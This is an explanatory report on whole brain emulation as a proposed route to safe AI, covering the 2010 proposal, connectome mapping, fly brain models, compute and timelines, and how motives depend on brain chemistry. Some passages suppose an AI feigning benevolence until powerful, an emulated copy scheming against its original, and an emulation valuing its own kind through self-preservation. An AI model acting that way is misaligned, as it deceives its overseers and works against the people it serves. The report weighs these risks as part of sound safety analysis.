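# Emulating human brains as a route to safe AI

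## The proposal to reach safe AI by copying a human brain

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a person's mind into software. Engineers would scan the person's brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a program that works as the brain does, so that it remembers, thinks and behaves as the person did. Nobody has done this for a human being. Some researchers see it as a route to safe artificial intelligence because the resulting AI would start out with the motives of someone they already know.

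*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), lists four research programs that they thought worth starting early. Its two-sentence proposal for "Stable brain emulations" would have neuroscientists investigate whether they could emulate individual people "with known motivations". Evolutionary theorists would look for ways to prevent dangerous evolutionary dynamics. These are a risk because software is easy to copy, and whatever copies itself fastest soon outnumbers the rest. Social scientists would develop legal and social frameworks to steer the effects in good directions.

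The proposal's only cited source for all of this was Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The roadmap helps with the neuroscience, but the workshop behind it deliberately avoided social and economic consequences, ethics, and personal identity, so work on the other two tasks started almost from nothing. The closest earlier work on them was *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), a short paper by Shulman, who also co-wrote the proposal, on how copies of one person might compete and band together.

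*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants, who had chosen to attend, thought emulation would offer a safer route to artificial general intelligence. In January 2010, Shulman gave an Oxford seminar on *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. The same year, *The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), put "Human-based AI first (if possible)" at the head of a list of maxims. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* was less favorable. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* list three supposed benefits of emulation from the book, with an objection to each. Interest grew again as AI progress sped up. The report on Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes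 emulations as software that is aligned with humans simply because it is based on human brains. In May 2024, Foresight Institute brought 60 experts to Berkeley to discuss how emulation and neurotechnology could help with AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want.

### What counts as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom call a program that matches what a brain does a simulation, and reserve the word emulation for a model that also reproduces the brain's internal causes. They define both terms formally in a footnote. Suppose a brain has a state $x(t)$ that changes with its inputs $I$ according to $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, and its output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A program with state $X(t)$, update rule $F$ and output function $G$ simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance.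 It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabeling of the states.

The definition is too demanding if taken strictly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until their behavior is unrelated. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy would then do something the original might well have done, though not necessarily what the original would have done on a given occasion.

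*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that produced it, so many different minds could have written the same pages.

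The same distinction applies to motives as to memories, which is why it matters for safety. Reproducing a kind person's recorded behavior gives little assurance that a program will be kind in situations the person never faced, such as having the power to do whatever it likes. Proponents of emulation hope that a copy of the person's brain would be kind in those situations too, because it would be kind for the same reasons as the person.

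A copy can meet the definition without being a good one. Zanichelli and colleagues measure faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the biological brain, and they call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. They report that complete maps of the connections between neurons exist so far only for small animals such as roundworms and fruit flies. Sandberg and Bostrom instead rank levels of success. A low level is an inventory of the brain's parts. A higher level is an emulation that shows the full range of behavior typical of the species. Above that is an emulation of one individual, which is closer to that person's brain than to any other and keeps most of the person's memories and skills.

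The 2010 proposal requires emulating a specific person, because nobody could predict which human motives a generic human mind would have. Even the description of individual emulation is incomplete for this purpose, since it mentions memories and skills but only implies motives. A copy could have all of the original's memories and still care a little less about other people. This report uses the term "motivation fidelity" for how closely an emulation's motives match those of its original, at the start and over time.

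### Why a copy looked safer than a design

Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an AI whose goal leaves people out more than a malicious one. Such an AI would find other uses for the energy and materials that people need to live, and it might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending. On that view, the designer has to get the goal right. But they wrote that human values are extremely complicated, in ways that introspection does not reveal. Anyone who tries to write them down will leave things out without noticing. Chalmers argues, for example, that if a powerful AI values scientific progress and is merely neutral about human existence, we cannot expect humans to survive in the long run.

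With a copy, nobody has to write anything down. Whatever it is in a person's neurons that makes cruelty repellent goes across with everything else, whether or not the people doing the copying know where it sits. This relies on a hypothesis of Sandberg and Bostrom's, that emulating a brain takes little understanding of the whole. One needs a database of the low-level parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, and the high-level behavior should then emerge by itself. (They do add that one needs enough theory to know which data matter, and for motives that may turn out to be a large qualification.)

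Another argument for emulation is that human minds are familiar. Chalmers concedes that human-based AI would probably inherit human failings, but these are at least failings that we understand well. Salamon, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, called emulations "a relatively known quantity" in a talk based on joint work with Shulman, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. A thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a laboratory that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and is preparing to emulate humans. Some onlookers are reassured because humanity has mostly avoided catastrophe in aligning human brains with human values, and they expect the same to be true of emulations modeled on those brains.

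That track record is some evidence, but it comes from people who had one body each, grew old, and lived among others about as strong as themselves. Software has none of those limits, and some motives have different effects in new circumstances, even if the copy is exact. Chalmers gives the example of self-preservation. An emulation that keeps this value perfectly might come to rate emulations above biological humans, because "people like me" would now mean other emulations. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* raises a similar worry. It uses a faster copy of a person as an existence proof that a more intelligent agent can be almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one, but adds that the copy may plausibly scheme against its original if, for instance, the original forces it to work all the time.

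The proposal also gives up a possible source of strong safety guarantees. In the same 2010 paper, the institute's main hope was what it called Friendly AI, a designed system whose motives stay benevolent while it rewrites itself. Because a program runs on almost perfectly deterministic hardware, the institute thought researchers might obtain strong guarantees about what such a system is trying to do, and that these would survive a million changes to its code. An emulation would run on the same chips, but its "code" would be a network of neurons that nobody designed, which Salamon compared to spaghetti. Trust in an emulation would have to rest on knowing the person, backed up by testing, rather than on proof.

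How much of a drawback this is depends on the alternative. Emulation offers a weaker guarantee than a provably friendly AI would, though Chalmers already thought it optimistic to expect provable designs to arrive first. More recent advocates set a much lower standard by comparing emulations with large language models. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue that includes Sandberg, discusses running alignment researchers as uploads at higher speed, and claims only that an upload of a human might come with a better guarantee than a large language model.

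### What "stable" has to mean

Yudkowsky and colleagues never say what makes a brain emulation stable. Elsewhere in the paper, they use "stable" to describe a single AI that keeps its motives while improving itself. Their requests to evolutionary theorists and social scientists make sense only if the word has a much broader meaning.

Even a single running emulation might stop wanting what its original wanted, because of its experiences, errors in copying, or changes somebody made to it. This is usually called value drift. Shulman expects that copies' values would ordinarily diverge as their experiences differ. His remedy is to keep a saved state from which identical copies can be started, and to delete each copy after a limited time, before it has changed much.

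Even if that works and no copy's values ever change, the mix of copies can still shift. If emulations of a ruthless person win more contracts than emulations of a gentle one, and so can afford more hardware and more copies, the average emulation becomes more ruthless. Competition can also push owners to tamper with their emulations. Shulman describes alterations that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values, which everyone then has to adopt to keep up. This worry draws on Robin Hanson's economic models of copied workers and Bostrom's 2004 essay on the future of human evolution.

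A society of well-meaning copies can still slide into disaster through war, tyranny, or a rushed attempt to build something more powerful. Salamon's talk calls emulation "not a stable state" in this sense, on the grounds that emulated researchers would go on to design other kinds of AI.

These kinds of stability can conflict. According to Shulman, the saved states that keep one copy's motives fixed would also let a government staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of identical loyalists, each reset before it could change its mind. Such a force might uphold a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Solving value drift in a single copy therefore does not guarantee a good society. Tyrannies have tended to fall partly because their servants changed their minds, and in the wrong hands the solution would remove that check.

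### What has to go right

Taken as an argument, the proposal is a chain of conditions, and all of them have to hold.

1. The copy is faithful, in motives as well as in skills. One of the objections in *Superintelligence 27* is that inheriting human values might take higher fidelity than making an agent that is economically useful. If so, emulations that can do a job will exist before emulations that anyone should trust, and there will be buyers for them.
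2. The person's motives are good, and other people know what they are. The 2010 paper asks only for "known", which is not the same thing. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile of the problem, makes the obvious point that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel.
3. The motives last. 80,000 Hours doubts that they would necessarily survive in the strange digital environment where the copy finds itself.
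4. Competition among copies does not select against those motives.
5. Laws and institutions hold, including across borders. Shulman suggests that regulation could impose large economic costs, so that a country which restrained its emulations might soon find itself at the mercy of one which did not.
6. Emulation arrives in time to matter. Chalmers thought it entirely possible that AI research of other kinds would get there first.

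The three disciplines that Yudkowsky and colleagues called on in 2010 cover copying a brain faithfully, competition and institutions. They asked no one to choose whose brain to copy, keep a single copy's motives from drifting, or ensure that emulation arrived soon enough. Shulman's own paper fills part of this gap by recommending careful selection, testing and cultivation of the first emulations.

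A single false condition can defeat the argument, and even if each condition looks likely, there can be considerable doubt that all six hold. For illustration, if each condition has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all six hold is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. If each has a 90% chance, the probability is about 53%.

This arithmetic is a little too pessimistic, because strength in some links can make up for weakness in others. If copies run only briefly before being reset, their motives need not be very durable, and strong institutions could contain a few badly chosen people. The arithmetic also leaves out how much the consequences of failure differ from link to link. If emulation comes too late, the world is roughly where it would have been anyway, unless the research has helped someone build neuromorphic AI. Such AI borrows principles from the brain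 without copying any particular person, and Bostrom considers it less safe than other kinds. If the copy is unfaithful, the world has gained a capable and easily copied mind that most people will mistake for someone they trust.

How long an emulation's motives have to stay good depends on what it is for. In the 2010 wording, a route to safe AI "may start with" emulation, so the job could be limited, such as a few years of research into how to build some other AI safely. Value drift depends on how much the copy lives through, and an emulation running at a hundred times human speed would live through a century each calendar year, so the limited job may be harder than it sounds, even if it sounds much easier than staying good forever.

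## How a brain would be copied and how far the work has come

Copying a brain takes six steps. Researchers record activity in living brains, preserve and image the tissue, trace the neurons and the synapses where they pass signals to each other, and assign each neuron and synapse its properties. They then run the result as a model and connect it to a body and a world. With present methods, imaging a brain in enough detail destroys it.

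Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed this work in five species. The table shows some of the best results they found up to September 2025, with newer maps added for the fruit fly.

| Species | Neurons | Individual neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About 150, 1.7 times a second | About ten complete maps | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
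| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Over 70,000, about once a second | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 3,000 neurons of a circuit that controls eye position |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Many of those in the upper third of the brain, 8 to 12 times a second | Brain and nerve cord | Over 127,000 neurons, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Up to 1 million, twice a second | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | About 230,000 neurons of visual cortex, with estimated wiring |
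| Human | 86 billion | Tiny areas, in clinical settings | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00008% of the brain | Test runs approaching brain size, with simplified neurons |

### Recording the living brain

Modelers need recordings of neural activity to tune a model and to check it. The usual method is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons light up when calcium enters them, as it does when they fire, and film the brain through a microscope. This covers a great many neurons, but the light rises and fades too slowly to show every spike, the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals. Electrodes detect single spikes but reach a few thousand neurons at most. In a newer method, voltage imaging, neurons light up in response to voltage instead of calcium. One team used it to follow 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish at over 200 frames a second, but presented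 data from only one fish.

Nobody has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, not even in the roundworm. The worm bends and stretches so much that its neurons are hard to track. In fruit flies, air-filled breathing tubes run through the brain and scatter light. In mice, microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 mm of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that would record all 70 million mouse neurons fast enough, apart from speculative devices such as "neural dust".

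A copy of a person would have to be based mainly on the structure of the dead brain. The plan is to measure both structure and activity in small animals, learn how structure determines activity, and apply the result to brains that are too large to record. Researchers have not yet solved this problem. Even in small animals, the recordings last minutes or hours, at most a hundredth of a lifetime, and they mostly miss the chemical signals that pass between neurons alongside the electrical ones.

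### Imaging and tracing

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, a laboratory preserves the brain with chemicals, cuts it into slices tens of nanometers thick, and photographs each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading.

Researchers spent 15 years producing the first connectome, a roundworm's, which was published in 1986. They traced the neurons by hand with colored pens. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the project cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Mapping a human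 brain for $1 billion would require cutting the cost to about one cent per neuron.

Human labor is a large part of the cost. In 2018, tracing one fly neuron took a person more than 11 hours on average. The FlyWire project, which published a complete map of an adult female fly's brain in October 2024, spent 33 person-years proofreading 139,255 neurons, or about half an hour per neuron if a person works 2,000 hours a year. Two larger fly maps from 2026 took about as long per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would take more than 20 million person-years. Newer AI methods make far fewer tracing errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think they make it feasible to map a few cubic millimeters of mammalian brain, but a human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters.

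So far, the largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped at this resolution is about one cubic millimeter of temporal cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues give its share of the whole brain as 0.00007% in one place and 0.000001% in another. They put the volume of the brain at 1,200 cubic centimeters, which makes the share

$$\frac{1\ \text{mm}^3}{1{,}200{,}000\ \text{mm}^3} \approx 0.00008\%,$$

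so 0.00007% is roughly right and 0.000001% is about 80 times too small. Even this flatters the state of the work, because proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons.

The largest mouse sample is also a cubic millimeter, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It is unusually valuable because the same team had recorded activity in that piece of cortex while the mouse was alive. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a $150 million program that includes two attempts to map samples of up to 10 cubic millimeters, about 2% of a mouse brain. Cuts in early 2025 seem to have hit the Harvard-led project, although its technical work appeared to be continuing without the agency's money. The Allen Institute leads the other project and plans to use two 91-beam electron microscopes over five years. Zanichelli and colleagues write that imaging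 a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. But if two microscopes can image 10 cubic millimeters in that time, a brain of 450 cubic millimeters would require about 90.

Light microscopes may eventually replace electron microscopes for this job. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under a light microscope, and they can label particular proteins at the same time. One team expanded mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in six and a half hours. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take one microscope over 300 years, or 300 microscopes a little over one year. Another group gives neurons a barcode made from 18 proteins, which lets software match broken pieces of the same cell. This made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as with a single color.

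The images also need a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometers, images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte, or a million terabytes, and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression so far shrinks such data up to 128-fold.

### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many synapses they share. The neuroscience writer Patrick Mineault points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that it does not show how strong a synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how the receiving neuron responds. Modelers have to get these values elsewhere.

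For the fly, software can predict from the images which chemical a neuron releases, and therefore whether it probably excites or inhibits its neighbors. In the zebrafish eye circuit, modelers set the strength of each connection by counting synapses. Mouse researchers have a large set of electrode measurements for many types of cell, but these describe a typical cell of each type rather than the particular cell in the map. Other teams use machine learning to find the missing values. For a particular human brain, nearly every value would have to come from the preserved structure or from averages over other people's neurons.

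Researchers have had a connectome of the roundworm for four decades, but it leaves out much of how the worm's nervous system works. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such signaling molecules, called neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included them. They also report that up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The 1986 connectome was pieced together from several worms, so it doesn't describe any individual. Nobody yet knows which of these details a copy must include to reproduce even simple behavior faithfully, let alone motives.

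### Running the model

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a working model in about the simplest way possible. Each neuron $i$ has a voltage $V_i$ that drifts back toward a resting level and moves up or down with its input $g_i$:

$$\tau \frac{dV_i}{dt} = (V_{\text{rest}} - V_i) + g_i$$

When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each time another neuron $j$ fires, $g_i$ changes by $W s_j n_{ij}$ and then decays. Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from $j$ to $i$, and $s_j$ is $+1$ if $j$ excites other neurons and $-1$ if it inhibits them. The team fitted only one number, $W$, which is the same for the whole brain. They chose it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron in the mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum rate.

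Shiu's team then compared 164 of the model's predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, with experiments on real flies, and 91% were correct. The model has only one fitted number, so most of that success must come from the wiring. But the success is limited to tracing short paths from a sense organ to a movement. The model's neurons fire only when stimulated, and it includes no learning. It also treats dopamine and serotonin as simply excitatory, whereas in a living brain they change how whole groups of neurons respond.

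Models of other animals trade coverage against detail. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the roundworm, covers only 136 neurons, but it divides them into pieces less than two micrometers long and includes 14 types of ion channel. It controls a simulated 96-muscle body, which zigzags toward an attractive chemical as a real worm does. simZFish, a 2024 zebrafish model, uses average firing rates for groups of neurons instead of modeling each neuron. Its builders also put it in a robot, which held its place in moving water using only vision.

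The mouse model in the table has about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. The Blue Brain Project built 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex by placing typical cells at realistic densities and connecting them where their branches came close. Neither model used a complete wiring map of a real animal. Human-scale simulations test only whether computers can simulate that many neurons. So far, models of larger brains have been based less on any particular individual.

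### How much computing it would take

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running one mouse neuron in real time takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For the 70 million neurons of a mouse, that comes to

$$70 \times 10^6 \times (0.3\text{ to }4) \times 10^6 \approx 2 \times 10^{13}\text{ to }3 \times 10^{14}$$

operations per second, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top-end AI chip can do that much arithmetic. But such a chip holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to eight of them just to fit.

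The same sum for 86 billion human neurons gives

$$86 \times 10^9 \times (0.3\text{ to }4) \times 10^6 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{16}\text{ to }3.4 \times 10^{17}$$

operations per second, and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. About 4,500 to 9,000 of the same chips could hold it. That is a large computer, but not an unthinkable one.

The human figure is a lower bound. It is based on modeling each neuron as a single point or as five connected compartments, which is far coarser than the worm model, and any further biology that turned out to matter would add to it. It also assumes that a human neuron has no more synapses to store than a mouse neuron. It leaves out data traffic between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues rank with memory as the main hardware bottleneck for mammalian brains. The figure is for one copy running at normal speed, and a copy running a hundred times faster would need a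 hundred times as many operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard missing data as a more fundamental limit than hardware.

### The Eon Systems fly

In early March 2026, a video on X showed a virtual fly walking toward food, stopping to clean its antennae, and then eating, beside a flickering picture of a fly brain. The video came from Eon Systems, a startup whose team includes Shiu, also a co-author of the 2025 survey. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly, and the posts drew millions of views. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the technical account that followed on March 10, made much more modest claims.

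The company had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a virtual body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, software activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model, which then computed its response. The software read the activity of a handful of output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain down to the nerve cord. It turned this activity into simple commands for the body. The body moved for 15 milliseconds, which changed what the fly sensed, and the cycle repeated.

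In effect, the connectome selected among a few actions. The neurons DNa01 and DNa02 controlled turning, oDN1 controlled forward speed, and others triggered grooming or feeding. Ready-made controllers, trained to imitate real flies, moved the legs by working out the steps and joint angles. In a living fly, the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, does much of this work. The model included none of the cord's neurons, which number about 20,000. A separate model of the visual system provided the simulated fly's vision, but Eon Systems describes that model's activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little influence on what the simulated fly did.

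The company defends the shortcut by comparing descending neurons to the steering wheel, accelerator and brake of a car. Someone who knows their positions can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. The company also lists many limits. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron should affect each movement, and used only a few of more than 1,000 descending neurons. Hunger, hormones and learning were largely missing, and a 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviors. The company says the result does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

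Some of the sharpest criticism came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which wants brain emulation to succeed. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, it argues that a body that can already walk will turn almost any signal into fly-like behavior, so a random number generator in place of the brain could have produced something similar. The virtual world also presented one task at a time, so there may have been only one sensible thing to do at each moment. The foundation would instead check whether the model's neurons fire in the patterns of a living fly, for example in the circuit that serves as the fly's compass, and whether the model carries the memories of one individual fly.

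These objections are right about the video, but they are weaker against the 2024 brain model, which Shiu's team had tested against real flies without using a virtual body. The video adds engineering to that evidence but very little biology. Andregg has replied that uploading comes in degrees. By that standard, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before anyone gave it a body, and the word "upload" no longer indicates whether anyone has copied a particular animal.

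With a person, ready-made software for fluent speech and good manners could hide a brain model that had lost the original's motives.

### Mapping the rest of the fly

Researchers have since published maps that include the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, covers the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, with about 160,000 neurons. A team of 155 proofreaders spent 38.6 person-years on the map. On September 3, 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the male counterpart in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the work.

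Both maps lack the lamina (a visual processing layer just behind the eye) and the ocellar ganglion (which serves the fly's three simple eyes). In the female map, only 18% of synapses so far have an identified cell on both sides.

The female map also suggests that a model without the nerve cord would lose more than realistic walking. Researchers used the wiring to estimate how strongly each neuron influences every other. The main influences on the muscles and organs of a body part usually come from sense organs in the same part. Brain regions for learning and navigation steer these local loops, which can also act without them. The estimates still need testing in living flies. If they are right, a brain model without a cord and a body lacks much of the system that the brain normally steers.

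Within days of the male map's release, people posted videos of "fly brains" playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault examined the projects with available code and found that most did not run the full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly was trained on one song, made little use of visual input, and could not play other songs. Some projects put so much trainable software around the connectome that the connectome itself hardly mattered. In Mineault's view, getting an intact connectome to sense and act by itself was still a research problem as of September 2026, even for a fly, which has about one neuron for every 500,000 in a human brain.

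### When a human emulation might arrive

Few people who work on emulation predict when a human brain will be emulated. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that if models of the electrical behavior of neurons are detailed enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. That would put a mouse emulation somewhere around the 2030s. By 2025, 0.2 percent of a mouse brain had been mapped, and most of that sample had not yet been proofread, so the early end of that range looks out of reach unless automation improves very quickly.

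More recent sources mostly describe the order of the work, with mouse brains coming before human ones. MRC LMB expects connectomics to move on to the mouse "and eventually humans". Zanichelli and colleagues think a successful mouse emulation is the milestone likely to trigger massive investment in a human one, and that a comprehensive mouse program would cost from $100 million to billions of dollars. Andregg's company hopes to go faster, and presents emulation as an engineering sprint rather than a decades-long research program.

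Between 1986 and 2025 the cost of mapping each neuron fell by a factor of 165, or by half about every five years. If it kept falling at that pace, a wiring map of one human brain would cost 100 billion dollars around 2060 and 1 billion in the 2090s. This forecast is unreliable because it rests on only two data points, from two different animals. Software that proofreads without human help could bring the dates forward by decades, while the size and complexity of human neurons could push them back. The dates are also for the map alone, not a working emulation. The roundworm's wiring was mapped by 1986, but the animal has still not been fully emulated.

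## Which parts of the brain a copy needs to keep a person's motives

A person's motives depend on more than one part of the brain. People are born with drives, such as hunger and an aversion to pain, and they learn to value other things, from money to a friend's good opinion. Chemicals in the brain and blood strengthen some of these wants and weaken others from hour to hour. Experience also keeps changing the synapses, so what a person wants shifts over the years. A copy would have to reproduce all of this to keep the person's motives.

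### Inborn drives and learned values

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, divides the brain into two subsystems. One, the learning subsystem, makes up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. It includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. In Byrnes's view, it can do very little at birth and learns everything from vision to planning.

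The steering subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It contains reflexes and inborn rules, such as which muscles to contract when vomiting. It also supplies what AI researchers call a reward function, a signal that is positive when a hungry person eats and negative when somebody punches them. The learning subsystem learns to value whatever tends to bring reward.

If this is right, a person's kindness depends on both systems. Some inborn mechanism makes other people's suffering unpleasant or their approval rewarding, and years of learning turn those reactions into loyalty to particular friends and opinions about fairness. Byrnes expects the inborn part to be hard to describe in words, because it would consist of rules about which signals in the hypothalamus set off which others. Words like "compassion" instead describe concepts that people learn partly by observing themselves.

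A copy with a perfect cortex and a slightly wrong hypothalamus would start with the original's opinions and loyalties, because the learning subsystem already stores them. But it would then learn from a different reward signal, and its values would gradually move toward whatever that signal rewarded. The fault might take months to become visible. The largest samples of mouse and human brain mapped synapse by synapse so far both come from the cortex, so they include none of the steering subsystem.

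Byrnes's division is a simplification, and neuroscientists disagree about how much structure genes give the cortex before birth. If genes give it a lot, some inborn motives may lie outside the steering subsystem. Byrnes is also unsure whether human social instincts use the same machinery as chimpanzees' instincts, but with different settings, or partly new machinery. A brief search of research on mice and rats found evidence of compassion but none of spite, which might mean that rodents lack spite or that nobody has measured it. Engineers have no agreed list of human social drives to check a copy against.

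### How motives change while intelligence survives

Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides unusually clear evidence that a chemical change can alter what people want. The disease kills neurons that supply dopamine to the upper part of the striatum, which helps control movement. Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Early in the disease, the lower part of the striatum, which is more involved in reward, keeps most of its dopamine. A dose of medicine that suits the upper part may therefore be too much for the lower part. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Scanferla and Djamshidian, 2026) reviews the evidence for this "dopamine overdose" hypothesis.

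Some patients on these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, which doctors call impulse-control disorders. Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, followed patients for five years and found a cumulative incidence of about 46%. The disorders were about four times as common (ratio 4.23, uncertainty range 1.78 to 10.09) in patients who had ever taken dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Higher doses and longer treatment were each associated with more disorders. The disorders gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking the drugs. The sample was 411 people who had had Parkinson's for five years or less, according to MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought*.

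Other studies found lower rates but a similar pattern. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) screened 470 patients in Luxembourg with one item from a standard rating scale. Of the 253 who took dopamine agonists, 15.4% had signs of a disorder, compared with 6.9% of the 217 who did not. A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, used a questionnaire and found such signs in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. Among the patients, the risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonists.

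None of these studies assigned drugs at random, so patients who took dopamine agonists may already have differed from the others. The effect of dose and patients' recovery after stopping the drugs are better evidence that the drugs are a cause. Scanferla and Djamshidian describe a man arrested for maiming and killing dozens of cats after he began taking the dopamine agonist ropinirole. He stopped attacking cats when he came off the drug. Another patient adopted cats while taking a similar drug, then felt an urge to kill them that distressed and confused him. Other patients become so generous that they give away more than they can afford.

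These patients mostly keep their general intelligence. Most comparisons using short screening tests find no difference between patients with and without the disorders, although results for working memory are mixed. According to *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*, patients with dementia have lower rates of these disorders, which suggests that general mental decline is not the cause. The same review cites some studies that link the disorders to low screening scores, and others that found affected patients did worse at planning, switching between rules, or a card game involving risky choices. The change is therefore not limited to motives, but people who can still talk, remember and reason may acquire new wants. Many do not see their new behavior as a problem, and their accounts often differ from their families'.

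Some researchers explain these disorders by distinguishing wanting from liking. On their theory, dopamine mainly makes people pursue a reward when something reminds them of it, and has less to do with how much they enjoy it. A copy with the wrong dopamine response might therefore enjoy everything its original enjoyed but pursue different things.

Damage to the frontal lobes can also change how people behave while sparing their intelligence. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man called EVR, who had lost parts of both frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumor. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt, could not keep a job, and divorced twice. One patient cannot show how common this is, but his case shows that intact memory and reasoning are poor evidence that everything else has survived.

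A wiring map would have revealed that EVR had lost brain tissue, but it would not show which drugs a Parkinson's patient was taking.

### What the worm's wiring map misses

The roundworm offers the best test so far of how well wiring predicts the flow of signals through a nervous system. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues held each of 113 worms still, activated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded how the other neurons in its head responded. Only 6% of the pairs of neurons they measured met their strict standard for a reliable response, and many pairs that share a synapse reliably showed no response.

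The team then built a model from the wiring. They set the strength of each connection from the anatomy and used gene activity to guess its sign (excitatory or inhibitory). Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model's $R^2$ was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than using the average response for every pair. The team then had a computer find the strengths and signs that best fit the measured responses. The fit improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs were probably not the only problem.

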